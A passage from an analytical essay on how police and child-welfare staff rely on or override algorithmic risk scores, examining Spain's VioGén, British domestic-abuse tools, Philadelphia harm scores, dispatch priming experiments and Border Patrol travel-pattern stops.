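The developers wanted most of the serious cases to score above the lower levels, but they also wanted the number of cases at each level to suit the resources police had for protection. The "low" rating an officer sees therefore depends on police resources as well as danger.

Until 2019 the form predicted any repeat violence, however minor. The ministry then added a second calculation for the risk of killing, which can raise the level automatically and alert judges and prosecutors. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the new form (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020). He declined to disclose the formula.

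Once VioGén has calculated a level, the screen shows a summary of the answers, and the officer indicates whether they agree with the level. In the version that González Álvarez and his co-authors describe, an officer who disagrees chooses another level and gives reasons. The final level comes with compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment, which ranges from 72 hours at extreme risk to 90 days for some women at low risk.

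### A figure from 2014

The ministry's book puts officers' agreement with the automatic risk level at around 95 per cent, citing Jorge Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid on the history of violence against women and the prediction of risk. *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género* (Sánchez López, 2019) lists the thesis among the main studies of VioGén. The ministry's book names Zurita as a contributor, so the figure comes from someone close to the system's developers.

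Others then repeated the figure, which AlgorithmWatch attributed to "a 2014 study" and Eticas to Zurita. In 2024 Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept the scores about 95 per cent of the time. The newspaper gives no date, sample or breakdown for the officials' figure, so it may be a new measurement or a repeat of the old one.

Eticas also gives the 95 per cent figure two different meanings. It first writes that officers leave the level unchanged 95 per cent of the time, and later that 95 per cent of officers decided not to change it. If every officer changed one level in twenty, the first claim would be true and the second false.

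The thesis's agreement rate is from 2014, so even if it is accurate, it can't show how officers responded to later risk levels. The ministry has replaced the form at least twice since then, in 2016 and 2019. According to Eticas's figures, the share of active cases at negligible risk fell from 68 per cent in 2015 to 45 per cent in 2021, while the share at medium risk doubled, although Eticas calls the distribution stable.

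### What 95 per cent agreement can hide

Suppose VioGén assesses 1,000 cases and gets 950 levels right. Officers keep 950 levels and change 50. To find out whether they rely on the program too much or too little, one has to count their decisions on right and wrong levels separately:

over-reliance = wrong levels accepted ÷ all wrong levels

under-reliance = right levels changed ÷ all right levels

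| Which 50 levels officers change | Wrong levels accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong ones | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 at random | About 47 of 50 | 95% | 5% |
| Only right ones | 50 of 50 | 100% | 5.3% |

In the first row officers catch every error. In the second they might as well roll a twenty-sided die. Agreement is 95 per cent in both, because it mixes the two kinds of decision:

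agreement = share right × (1 − under-reliance) + share wrong × over-reliance

If officers agree with the automatic risk level 95 per cent of the time and 95 per cent of the levels are right, then under this equation over-reliance is 19 times under-reliance, but it could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

The 95 per cent acceptance rate would be stronger evidence of over-reliance if VioGén were wrong more often. If 200 of the 1,000 levels were wrong, officers who changed only 50 must have accepted at least 150 wrong ones, or 75 per cent of the errors. Anyone who cites the acceptance rate as evidence against the police therefore first has to show that the program makes many mistakes.

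VioGén probably gets more than 50 in 1,000 risk levels wrong. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by López Ossorio's team that measured the program's accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with repeat violence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The results ranged from 0.658 to 0.8. At the bottom of that range, the program would put about one pair in three in the wrong order. That doesn't translate directly into a number of wrong levels, but it suggests that 95 per cent right is an optimistic figure.

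Wrong levels are also hard to identify. According to the interior ministry, about 14 per cent of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again, as did 8 per cent of those rated at negligible risk. Those ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, just as a forecast of a 14 per cent chance of rain isn't wrong just because it rains. Researchers could estimate over-reliance by having specialists investigate and grade a random sample of cases without seeing VioGén's level, then comparing their grades with the automatic ones and with officers' decisions.

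The agreement rate is also harder to interpret because, under the current rules, officers may raise a level but not lower it. If VioGén rates a woman as high risk and the officer thinks medium would be enough, the officer has to keep the high rating, and the case counts as agreement.

### Trust, workload, blame and the officer's own answers

Officers may simply trust VioGén. Officials told The New York Times that police were sceptical at first, but that the system soon became part of everyday work. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says officers trust the scores despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias. The agreement rate alone can't show automation bias, and an officer with little experience of partner violence may be right to trust a form based on thousands of cases.

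Workload gives officers a reason to accept a level whether or not they trust it, because raising it adds work. A commander in Seville told the newspaper that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each. Under the current deadlines, an officer with 100 women at low risk, all with court orders against the men, has to reassess about 12 a week. If the officer raised ten of them to high risk, the total would rise to about 20 a week, and those ten would also need more patrols. When a unit can't manage all the required measures, officers have to tell their superiors and record the problem in VioGén.

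Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's observation that officers relied more on the automatic level when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This is the most direct evidence for the workload explanation, but Eticas gives no figures. Comparing busy and quiet stations with similar cases would be a better test.

Fear of blame could lead officers either to keep the automatic risk level or to raise it. A low score may protect them from blame if the woman is attacked later, much as the bail recommendation seems to have done for judges in Kentucky. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, said that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. But Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, thinks people blame officers for failing to monitor the system when it goes wrong. Officers who expected that would have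 good reason to raise the level in doubtful cases, since people are unlikely to blame them for protecting a woman too well. Both comments are opinions rather than measurements. Officers seldom raise the level, which fits Pavlou's view better, but the reason could also be that they have no time for more patrols.

Officers' own answers must explain at least part of their agreement with the automatic level. They interview the woman, decide whether the man's jealousy counts as extreme, and tick the boxes from which the score is calculated. An officer who thinks the woman is in serious danger will probably answer yes to more of the doubtful questions, which will raise the level without an override. Under the 2025 rules, officers can also fill in the form again as often as necessary before the police report goes to court, within a limit of 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the report. If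 an officer finds the level too low, goes back to a witness and changes two answers, the final record may show that the officer agreed with the automatic level.

González Álvarez and his co-authors offer a hint that something like this happens. When they checked the follow-up assessment form, the risk levels differed somewhat from those in the original validation. They weren't surprised, because the specialised officers who do this work make "efficient" use of the system according to their own judgement and experience. This may mean that officers choose some answers to get a particular risk level.

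So the 95 per cent probably understates officers' influence on the level. But their agreement with the score is not an independent second opinion. In Hemid's case, neighbours who had heard her screams said police never interviewed them, and a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Anything missing from Hemid's interview was missing from both the score and the officer's own view. Another woman, Luz, told The New York Times that VioGén repeatedly graded her as low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell police everything. Her level eventually rose to extreme with a lawyer's help.

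### Fifty-five of 98 killings

Partners or former partners killed at least 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after VioGén had assessed the women's risk. The ministry would not disclose those women's risk levels, so The New York Times reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency had published between 2010 and 2022. The reports listed risk levels for 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom VioGén had graded as negligible or low risk.

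Of the 98 women killed, 55 (56 per cent) were at negligible or low risk, but that isn't VioGén's error rate, because 83 per cent of active cases in 2024 were at those two levels. If the program had assigned levels at random in the same proportions, about 81 of the 98 would have been at those levels, so the levels seem to contain some information about who is in danger. On these figures, women at medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the rest.

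An older count looks much worse for the program. AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked judicial document on 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Fourteen of the women had been assigned one of the two lowest risk levels. In 2015, the first year in Eticas' table, 94 per cent of active cases were at those levels, so assigning levels at random in the same proportions would also have put about 14 of the 15 women there. Fifteen deaths are too few to prove that the old levels were useless for predicting killings, but nothing in this count suggests that they helped.

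Both comparisons are rough. The share of women at each level changed over the years, and a count of active cases on one date excludes some of the women assessed. The 98 women may also be unrepresentative. If all of them are among the 247, the share of the 247 at the two lowest levels could be anywhere from 22 to 83 per cent, depending on the levels the ministry has withheld. Also, if patrols saved some women at high risk, those women don't appear among the dead, so the count makes VioGén look worse at spotting danger than it was.

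The ministry told The New York Times that it objects to the count for other reasons. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the one assessed. Killings are also hard to predict because they are so rare, with about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women in the system killed after an assessment. The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence, and points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent.

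The objection about rarity is sound, but the 0.03 per cent figure is little evidence of the quality of the levels, since it would be the same if VioGén had graded every one of these women as low risk and the same number had died. The fall in repeat attacks is more encouraging, but it happened alongside new laws, courts and support services, and there is no comparison group. Researchers whom Eticas cites think there can't be one, for legal, ethical and social reasons. Even if its levels are mediocre, VioGén may well have saved lives through its follow-up calls and patrols, which many of these women would not have had before 2007.

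The killings also do not show how often officers were too deferential, because that depends on what each officer could have found out at the time. The case of Stefany González Escarraman comes closest, because the warning sign was in her own statement, which both the police and the judge had access to. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén graded her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing that level and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

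### No more "negligible" risk

Since 30 June 2025 VioGén has had four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the old lowest level, literally "not appreciated", seemed contradictory in some cases where men later committed serious attacks. That level was supposed to mean the risk that any woman in the general population faces. "Low" now means the risk that the average woman who has reported violence faces.

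"Low" is a more accurate label than "negligible", because a woman who has just reported her partner is hardly in the same position as a woman chosen at random. The old division partly survives in the deadlines for reassessment. Under the previous rules, police had to reassess women at low risk within 60 days and women at negligible risk within 90, according to a conference poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Police must now reassess women at low risk within 60 days if a court order is in force and within 90 days if not.

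The protocol gives the officer the final decision, whether or not they agree with VioGén, but its detailed rules let officers only raise the risk level, and only because of signs that the form's questions don't capture. Read strictly, this lets an officer add a missing fact but not dispute how much weight the program gave an answer. Suppose a man waits outside a woman's door every night. The officer ticks the box for stalking, but VioGén still rates the risk "low", which seems far too low to the officer. Because the form already covers stalking, the officer would need to cite something else to raise the level. The form has dozens of questions, so there may be little else to cite, and a high agreement rate could result from this rule as much as from officers' trust in the program.

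The new levels will also make agreement rates hard to compare over time. Suppose officers used to change 50 levels in every 1,000, and 20 of those changes were from negligible to low. Removing "negligible" makes those 20 changes impossible, so agreement would rise from 95 to 97 per cent even if officers trusted the automatic level no more than before.

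## Whether officers or scores predict better

Spanish officers who keep VioGén's risk level do harm only when they would have chosen a better one. Whether officers should generally defer to a program therefore depends on whether the officers or the program is right more often when they disagree. To measure this, researchers need records of what officers predicted without a score and what happened afterwards. British forces have such records because their officers have graded domestic abuse cases for years without software.

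### Eleven per cent of the repeat attacks

In Greater Manchester, officers grade each case standard, medium or high risk, using the DASH answers and their own judgement. Victims in high-risk cases get protective services. The economist Jeffrey Grogger and his co-authors compared these grades with calls to the police about serious violence or sexual offences over the next 12 months. In a talk on the project, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger (2024) described about 154,000 incidents between male and female partners from 2014 to 2019.

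The officers' grades had an area under the curve of 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. Officers had graded only 11 per cent of the cases with a serious repeat attack as high risk. These two figures imply that they also graded about 8 per cent of the other cases as high risk, so a high grade was a very weak warning of a serious repeat attack.

Statistical models did better. One that used only the DASH answers reached 0.60, and one that used police records of the couple's past reached 0.64. Adding the DASH answers to the records made little difference. These results are still modest, slightly below the lowest figure for VioGén.

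A 2025 policy brief from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, makes the gap look much larger. Among 16,203 cases with 1,917 repeat attacks, officers had missed 1,702, and a model could have caught up to 1,234 more than they did. The brief also gives the model an error rate of 6.1 per cent. If this is the share of its "safe" predictions that turned out wrong, the model must have flagged more than half of all cases:

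| | Officers' high grades | Model using criminal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | About 1,400 | About 8,500 |
| Repeat attacks caught | 215 | About 1,450 |
| Precision | 15% | 17% |

Most of the model's advantage in this table comes from flagging six times as many cases. If police had added about 7,100 cases at random to the ones they graded high, they would have caught about 820 more attacks. The model's better predictions account for the other 400 or so. Officers could probably have done better than random by adding cases they had graded medium, which the comparison counts as misses.

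Five out of six of the model's flags would be false alarms, too many for a force to offer protection in every flagged case. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the model only to decide which calls to answer first. Police would then need a better questionnaire to separate the real dangers from the false alarms.

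The comparison also favors the models because the researchers trained and tested them on violence reported to the police. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes in its summary of the study that the models can predict only reported violence. If an officer graded a woman as high risk because she seemed too frightened to call again, and she never did, the officer's grade counts as a mistake.

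### The form or the officers?

People disagree about why the grades are so poor. The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) quotes one defender of DASH who blames "police officers' values and behaviours". Marsha Scott, who heads Scottish Women's Aid, calls the form itself "deeply flawed". After a murder, the police watchdog for England and Wales found that the officer who had done the assessment was inexperienced and poorly supervised, and that the form let officers tick "don't know" where further questions might have produced a yes.

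In Manchester, a model that used only the DASH answers predicted better than the officers who had collected them, so the answers contain some information that officers don't use well. But the model was still mediocre, and police records predicted better than the whole questionnaire did.

Grogger's talk describes several ways officers misread the answers. A man's threat to kill his partner raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of a serious repeat attack. Injuries and threats to children had similar effects. Officers also gave weight to rare signs, such as strangulation or the use of a weapon, but none to the man's problems with alcohol or drugs, which predict further violence and are present in nearly 40 per cent of incidents.

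Some of this may be reasonable, though the neglect of alcohol is harder to defend. The study counts a killing and a serious assault as the same outcome, but an officer who hears of a death threat may be trying to prevent a killing in particular. It could then make sense to protect the threatened woman even if another woman is more likely to be assaulted.

Officers also have little chance to learn how to assess risk. Grogger cites research in three forces where very few officers could remember any training on risk assessment, and where they got hardly any feedback on their grades. He doubts that training would be enough, because doctors who read chest X-rays train for many years and an algorithm still does better than almost two-thirds of them. London police recruits, by comparison, spend 16 weeks in the classroom to cover their whole job.

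### When protection hides a correct prediction

An accurate prediction can look inaccurate if police act on it. Suppose an officer grades 100 women as high risk, and 40 of them would be attacked without help. Police protect all 100 and prevent 30 of the attacks. The records then show ten attacks and 90 apparent false alarms, so the officer's precision seems to be 10 per cent instead of 40. If 12 per cent of the women with lower grades are attacked, the officer appears to do worse than chance.

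This is the **censoring** problem, in which the prediction leads to an action that changes the outcome, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. It affects programs too, because a model trained on these records would rate women like those 100 as fairly safe, although they were safe only because police protected them.

The usual solutions only work if cases are assigned to officers at random. Strict and lenient officers then get similar cases, so the cases that lenient officers leave unprotected show what would have happened without protection in the cases that strict officers protect. But forces don't assign officers to incidents at random, so Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) developed another method in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, which Grogger outlines in his talk.

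It uses a causal forest, a large set of decision trees that sort cases into groups with similar recorded facts. Within each group, the program compares cases where police intervened with cases where they didn't, and estimates how much the intervention changed the risk. The researchers then use that estimate and the actual outcomes to infer what would probably have happened without the intervention.

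For example, suppose that police protection reduces the risk of attack in a certain kind of case from 30 to 20 per cent. If police protect 100 such women, 80 are not attacked, but ten of those 80 would have been attacked without protection. For one in eight of the women who stayed safe, therefore, a prediction of attack was correct but looks like a false alarm.

After this correction, officers had more correct predictions and fewer false alarms, but Grogger and colleagues still found their performance to be low, and in some cases worse than chance. The correction could not have improved the officers' results much, because the protective services seem to have prevented very little violence. According to the talk, they reduced serious repeat violence by only 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero and would be about ten attacks among 1,400 high-risk cases. Charging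 the man reduced it by about five percentage points, so even if police had charged every man in those cases, only about 70 more correct predictions would have looked like false alarms.

These estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among cases with the same recorded facts, it is effectively random which ones police act on. But officers at the scene can see things that never get into the records. If they give high grades to women who are in more danger than their records suggest, those women will be attacked more often than the comparison group, and protection will look less effective than it is. The correction for protection would then be too small, and officers would be better at predicting than the study suggests.

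### Some officers know more than the form

Grogger and his co-authors found evidence that at least some officers use such knowledge well. More skilled officers improved their predictions with information that the questionnaire didn't capture. Less skilled officers also used such information, but it made their predictions less accurate.

The same rule about overrides could therefore help with one officer and do harm with another. A force that told everyone to follow the score would lose what its skilled officers know, while one that told everyone to trust their own judgement would keep the less skilled officers' mistakes.

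A force would have trouble telling the two groups apart. For the analysis described in the talk, Grogger included only officers with at least 100 cases. At Manchester's average rates, an officer with 100 cases gives about nine high grades, and about 12 of the cases lead to a serious repeat attack. An officer who gave nine high grades at random would have about a one in three chance of missing every attack, and another might catch three by luck. A force would need many more cases, or several years in which the same officers came out ahead, before it could reasonably give some officers more freedom than others.

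Grogger favours replacing officers' predictions with an algorithm's. He cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms did at least as well as human judgement about three-quarters of the time, and newer research in which people usually made decisions worse by overruling an algorithm. But the Manchester officers had no algorithm to overrule, so their grades show only how well they predict alone. An officer who sees a score and departs from it only for a specific reason might predict better than they did.

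### DARAT and the 46.83 per cent

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have reported a similar comparison for DARAT, the domestic abuse tool they were developing. It is a random forest, a set of decision trees that each vote on the grade. It uses facts about the incident, both people's police records from the previous two years and, where available, the DASH answers. The developers found that DASH grades matched what happened over the following year in 46.83 per cent of cases. An early version of DARAT was right in roughly 67 per cent.

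The developers judged both tools by DARAT's definitions. "Standard" means no further domestic offence within the year, "medium" means a less serious one, and "high" means an offence from a list of serious ones. Officers using DASH were never asked to predict these outcomes. An officer who graded a case as standard because serious harm seemed unlikely would be counted as wrong if the man later committed a minor domestic offence, such as breaking a window.

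Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well DARAT finds the dangerous cases, as it was for the Basque form. The developers also found DARAT nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to the most serious outcomes, but they don't give the percentages. If DASH identified 11 per cent of serious cases, as it did in Manchester, DARAT would identify about a third.

The developers list censoring among the risks. They planned to leave out suspects who were in prison and so couldn't reoffend. They thought earlier police protection had probably not changed many outcomes, since so many serious cases had still occurred. This fits the Manchester estimate. The problem could get worse once officers use DARAT, because its warnings would change the data for the next version. The standard remedy is to leave some cases outside the system for comparison. This could mean withholding a warning about a woman in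 danger, and the developers call it ethically complicated.

The public record of DARAT dates from 14 October 2022 and shows no updates since. It describes a tool in development that officers did not yet use for decisions, with bias checks and a trial still to come. There is no public information on whether either force has gone further.

West Yorkshire Police have a comparable tool that is closer to use. Its developers trained it on a quarter of a million domestic abuse incidents and tested it on another quarter of a million, according to the *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. A six-month trial in Leeds was due to start in 2025, with accuracy measured after 12 months. Officers are supposed to make their own assessment before the tool generates a score, so the force will have both an officer's prediction and a score for the same case.

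The force had first planned a shadow pilot, in which the program would have run without affecting decisions. That would have been a better test of the scores' accuracy, because in the trial a high score may lead to protection that prevents the attack, making the score look wrong.

According to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, the College of Policing accepts that predictive models could inform decisions about risk. But it doesn't believe existing models can replace the first interview with the victim or wholly replace professional judgement. The models' results in Manchester are a reason to question the claim about professional judgement. They give little reason to drop the interview, where officers can also learn what help a woman needs.

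### Detectives against a spreadsheet

In *Harm-focused offender triage and prioritization*, Ratcliffe and Kikuchi compared three lists of the city's worst gun offenders that Philadelphia police could choose from: 60 people chosen by crime analysts in ten high-crime districts, 60 chosen by detectives in a gun violence task force, and the 60 with the highest harm scores in the same ten districts. A person's harm score was the sum of the points given to each of their arrests for seriousness. An arrest kept its full points for three years and then lost value, down to 6 per cent in the tenth year.

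| List | Average harm score | Average gun crime arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Crime analysts | 24.1 | 3.13 |
| Detectives | 21.4 | 3.72 |
| Harm score | 48.4 | 5.42 |

Ratcliffe and Kikuchi conclude that the score identifies harmful offenders better than experience or intuition. But comparing average scores can't test this, because the people with the highest scores will always have a higher average than anyone else's selection from the same districts. Comparing gun arrests is little better, because those arrests add points to the score. Neither measure shows who later shot someone.

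Only five of the detectives' 60 names were also on the harm score list. The detectives may have overlooked dangerous people, or they may have known about people whom police had never managed to arrest. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi acknowledge that someone who runs a criminal group but leaves the crimes to others could have a low score. They also mention that several people on each of the three lists became victims of gun violence within a year, but they give no numbers to show which list predicted this best.

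The score also depended on professional judgement. In an early version, people with many arrests for drug possession ranked high, which didn't suit a list of violent offenders, so the department left out drug arrests that involved no weapon. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi recommend starting with the score and letting detectives adjust the list. This is sensible, but the department would have to keep both versions and compare them with later shootings to find out whether the adjustments help.

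### Scores that went wrong

Following a score is clearly a mistake when the score comes from a technical fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 a program had given most reports a score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For more than a year, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so some scores were too low or too high.

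Staff investigated 66 per cent of reports marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that staff had recognised real problems.

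Before the program was introduced, staff investigated 58 per cent of the reports that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent, so they weren't ignoring it. They seem to have used the score while still noticing many of its errors, although they investigated more than half of the reports that the program wrongly marked as mandatory.

The hotline staff had several advantages. They had heard the caller's account, and they had time to look up the family's history in the county's database, where the information that the program had read as zero was still correct. They had also made these decisions before there was a score, and the researchers wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The program didn't show its inputs. Seeing them might have helped staff spot the fault, or might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the database.

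Council staff in Bristol, England, also noticed when scores got worse. Avon and Somerset Police had built two models to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, using data from the police, the city council and other agencies. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the force later stopped using the council's data because it wanted to cover areas outside the city. Staff then found that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models.

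These staff could catch the errors because they already knew the children. One of them used to check all 30 names on the list, but stopped because it took so much time. A patrol officer who stops a stranger has less to go on. He may see the score on a phone with no time to open the file, and opening it won't help if it has the same error as the score. Officers may also disregard correct information on the screen, as the Colombian captains did with the reporting rates. An officer at a domestic incident is in a better position, because he can learn things that aren't in the database by talking to the victim and seeing the state of the room.

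## How a score shapes the stop and the encounter

Officers have usually heard something about a case before they see the scene. In November 2014, an officer responding to a report of someone on a playground pointing a gun at people shot Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice was 12 and had been playing with an airsoft pistol.

### A phone or a gun

The criminologist Paul Taylor tested how much a dispatcher's message can affect an officer's decision to shoot in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The 306 serving officers who took part were volunteers, mostly male patrol officers, according to Police1, a news site for police. They carried laser guns, listened to a recorded call about a possible trespasser and faced a large video screen. On it, a man who fitted the description quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket.

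Taylor assigned officers at random to hear the call alone or with one of two updates. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from the University of Colorado Denver, gives the results:

| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

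Taylor attributes the rise to confirmation bias under time pressure. But a report of a gun is also evidence, so officers who hear one should need less visual proof, just as a supervisor should need less evidence from a file after it has been flagged. If officers in all three groups could tell a phone from a gun equally well, the response criteria of those given the two different updates differed by about 1.9 standard deviations. The worthless labels in the face recognition experiment made a difference of only 0.2.

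Whether officers relied too much on the message depends on how often dispatchers are wrong. A correct update cut the error rate by 22 percentage points, and a false one raised it by 34. In this simulation, updates about men with phones would therefore prevent more mistaken shootings than they caused if fewer than 39 per cent of the updates were false.

Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time. How much this helps depends on how the message affects officers. It may bring them closer to deciding to shoot before they see anything, and a longer look can then correct the mistake. Extra time would help less if the message makes the phone itself look more like a gun.

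In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, a preliminary study from 2020, Forepaugh found that the threat in a dispatch message affected decisions in a simulator more than the suspect's race did.

### How "high risk" differs from "holding a gun"

Suppose a dispatcher tells the patrol looking for Hale that he is high risk. Like the message about the gun, this reaches the officers before they see him, and they can't easily check it on the way. The warning could make them more likely to see a threat when he reaches into his pocket.

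Officers can check a report of a gun by looking at a man's hands, but a high score is a forecast, and nothing Hale does in the next minute can prove it wrong. If he is calm, the officers may think he is hiding something.

The forecast also covers a much longer period than the encounter. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of flagged cases led to serious violence within a year. Spread evenly over the year, that is about a one in 1,200 chance each day. The risk is higher on a night when Hale has just threatened his partner, but the score predicts violence against her, not against an officer at the roadside. An officer who hears only "high" may miss that distinction.

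Unlike a wrong message, which affects one call, a wrong score can affect every encounter until somebody corrects it. A low score could also keep officers from overreacting and so prevent mistakes, as the update about the phone did. Taylor tested messages about what a man was holding, so the effect of scores may be much larger or smaller.

Some agencies may tell officers to trust software over what they find at the scene. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, on a face recognition app that US immigration officers use. According to Thompson, officials said an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. The app matches faces and doesn't score risk, but an officer who followed this rule could no longer correct its mistakes.

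### Fresno's red, yellow and green

The police in Fresno, California, were among the first in the United States to use threat scores for emergency calls. Their software, Beware, searched court records, social media posts and other public records, and rated a person or an address red, yellow or green, as Walsh (2016) described in *Some Police Now Analyze Your “Threat Score”*. Critics worried that the software would misread something and lead police to respond too harshly. The department replied that officers never saw the score, which only helped dispatchers guide the response.

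Keeping the score from officers doesn't answer the critics. The officers in Taylor's experiment saw no score, yet a few words from a dispatcher doubled their error rate. A dispatcher who sees a red score may send a second car or advise caution, and the officers will infer danger from that.

Hiding the colour from officers also makes it harder to correct. An officer might know that the family at an address moved in last month, in which case a red rating probably belongs to the previous tenant. But the officer can't point this out without knowing about the rating. One possible advantage of hiding it is that a dispatcher with enough time could read the records and pass on only what matters, such as a recent threat with a weapon.

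### Stopped for a suspicious journey

The US Border Patrol uses software to help choose whom to stop, whereas in Fresno the software rated people only after somebody had called the police. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) report that cameras record number plates across the country and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop the driver.

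The local officer usually gives a different reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they wall off the real reason. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

Border Patrol has treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Tau and Burke couldn't find out exactly what the algorithm counts as an odd route or a quick return. Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, told them that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections. It declined to give details, citing national security.

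Officers can remain suspicious of a driver after a search finds no contraband. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop because his vehicle might contain contraband. The search found none, but it did find thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo worked for a firm that carries parcels to families in Mexico, and his supervisor said the cash was customers' payments. The officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering, but prosecutors never charged him.

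The tip may have made the cash look criminal, much as the message about a gun made the phone look dangerous. But an officer might have found that much cash suspicious without a tip, and one case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Nobody has published figures on how often the flags are right. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85 per cent of searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful stop based on travel patterns alone. After an hour-long stop that found nothing, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These accounts come from different places and may measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a success rate.

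### Financial records

The Border Patrol units that analyse financial records are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, Cox reported in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (404 Media, September 2026). There are at least two, one near the Canadian border and one near the Mexican border.

One team flagged Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. Sergeant James Beck of the state highway patrol told Olson he had stopped him because his number plate was "a little bit obstructed". In his report, Beck wrote that a Border Patrol analyst had told him of "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. In his own document, the analyst mentioned financial patterns associated with drugs. He had also looked at Olson's previous arrests,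 Gizmodo reports in *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

Officers found cannabis products in the car. Olson said he was taking the products home to Wisconsin from the licensed California farm where he worked. Authorities charged him with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute. The flag led police to something illegal, but one case doesn't show how many other drivers they stopped without finding anything illegal.

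Olson learned about the flag only because prosecutors had to give him documents. Drivers released with a warning normally get no such documents, so the known cases mostly involve people who faced charges or sued. These cases may be unusual in either direction.

Customs and Border Protection told 404 Media that it uses "intelligence-informed analysis" consistent with the law and privacy protections. It wouldn't say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency has also refused to explain how it obtained the records.

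### Can a score justify a stop?

American police need **reasonable suspicion** to stop someone for a suspected crime. Officers must have specific facts suggesting that the particular person is involved, but they need less evidence than for an arrest, which requires probable cause.

Police who use whisper stops largely avoid the question of whether a score is enough to justify a stop. The Supreme Court ruled in Whren v. United States (1996) that police may stop a driver for a real traffic offence even if they have another motive, so prosecutors can defend the stop without mentioning the algorithm. Officers still need consent or probable cause to search the car, but the ACLU of Maine argues that intimidated drivers often consent.

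The method fails if the traffic offence didn't happen. Babb stopped Alek Schott in March 2022 after Border Patrol had noticed his overnight trip from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border. He had gone there for a business meeting. Babb said Schott had drifted over the line at the edge of the road, but Schott's law firm, the Institute for Justice (2023), said in its complaint that video showed him staying in his lane. Deputies searched the car and found nothing.

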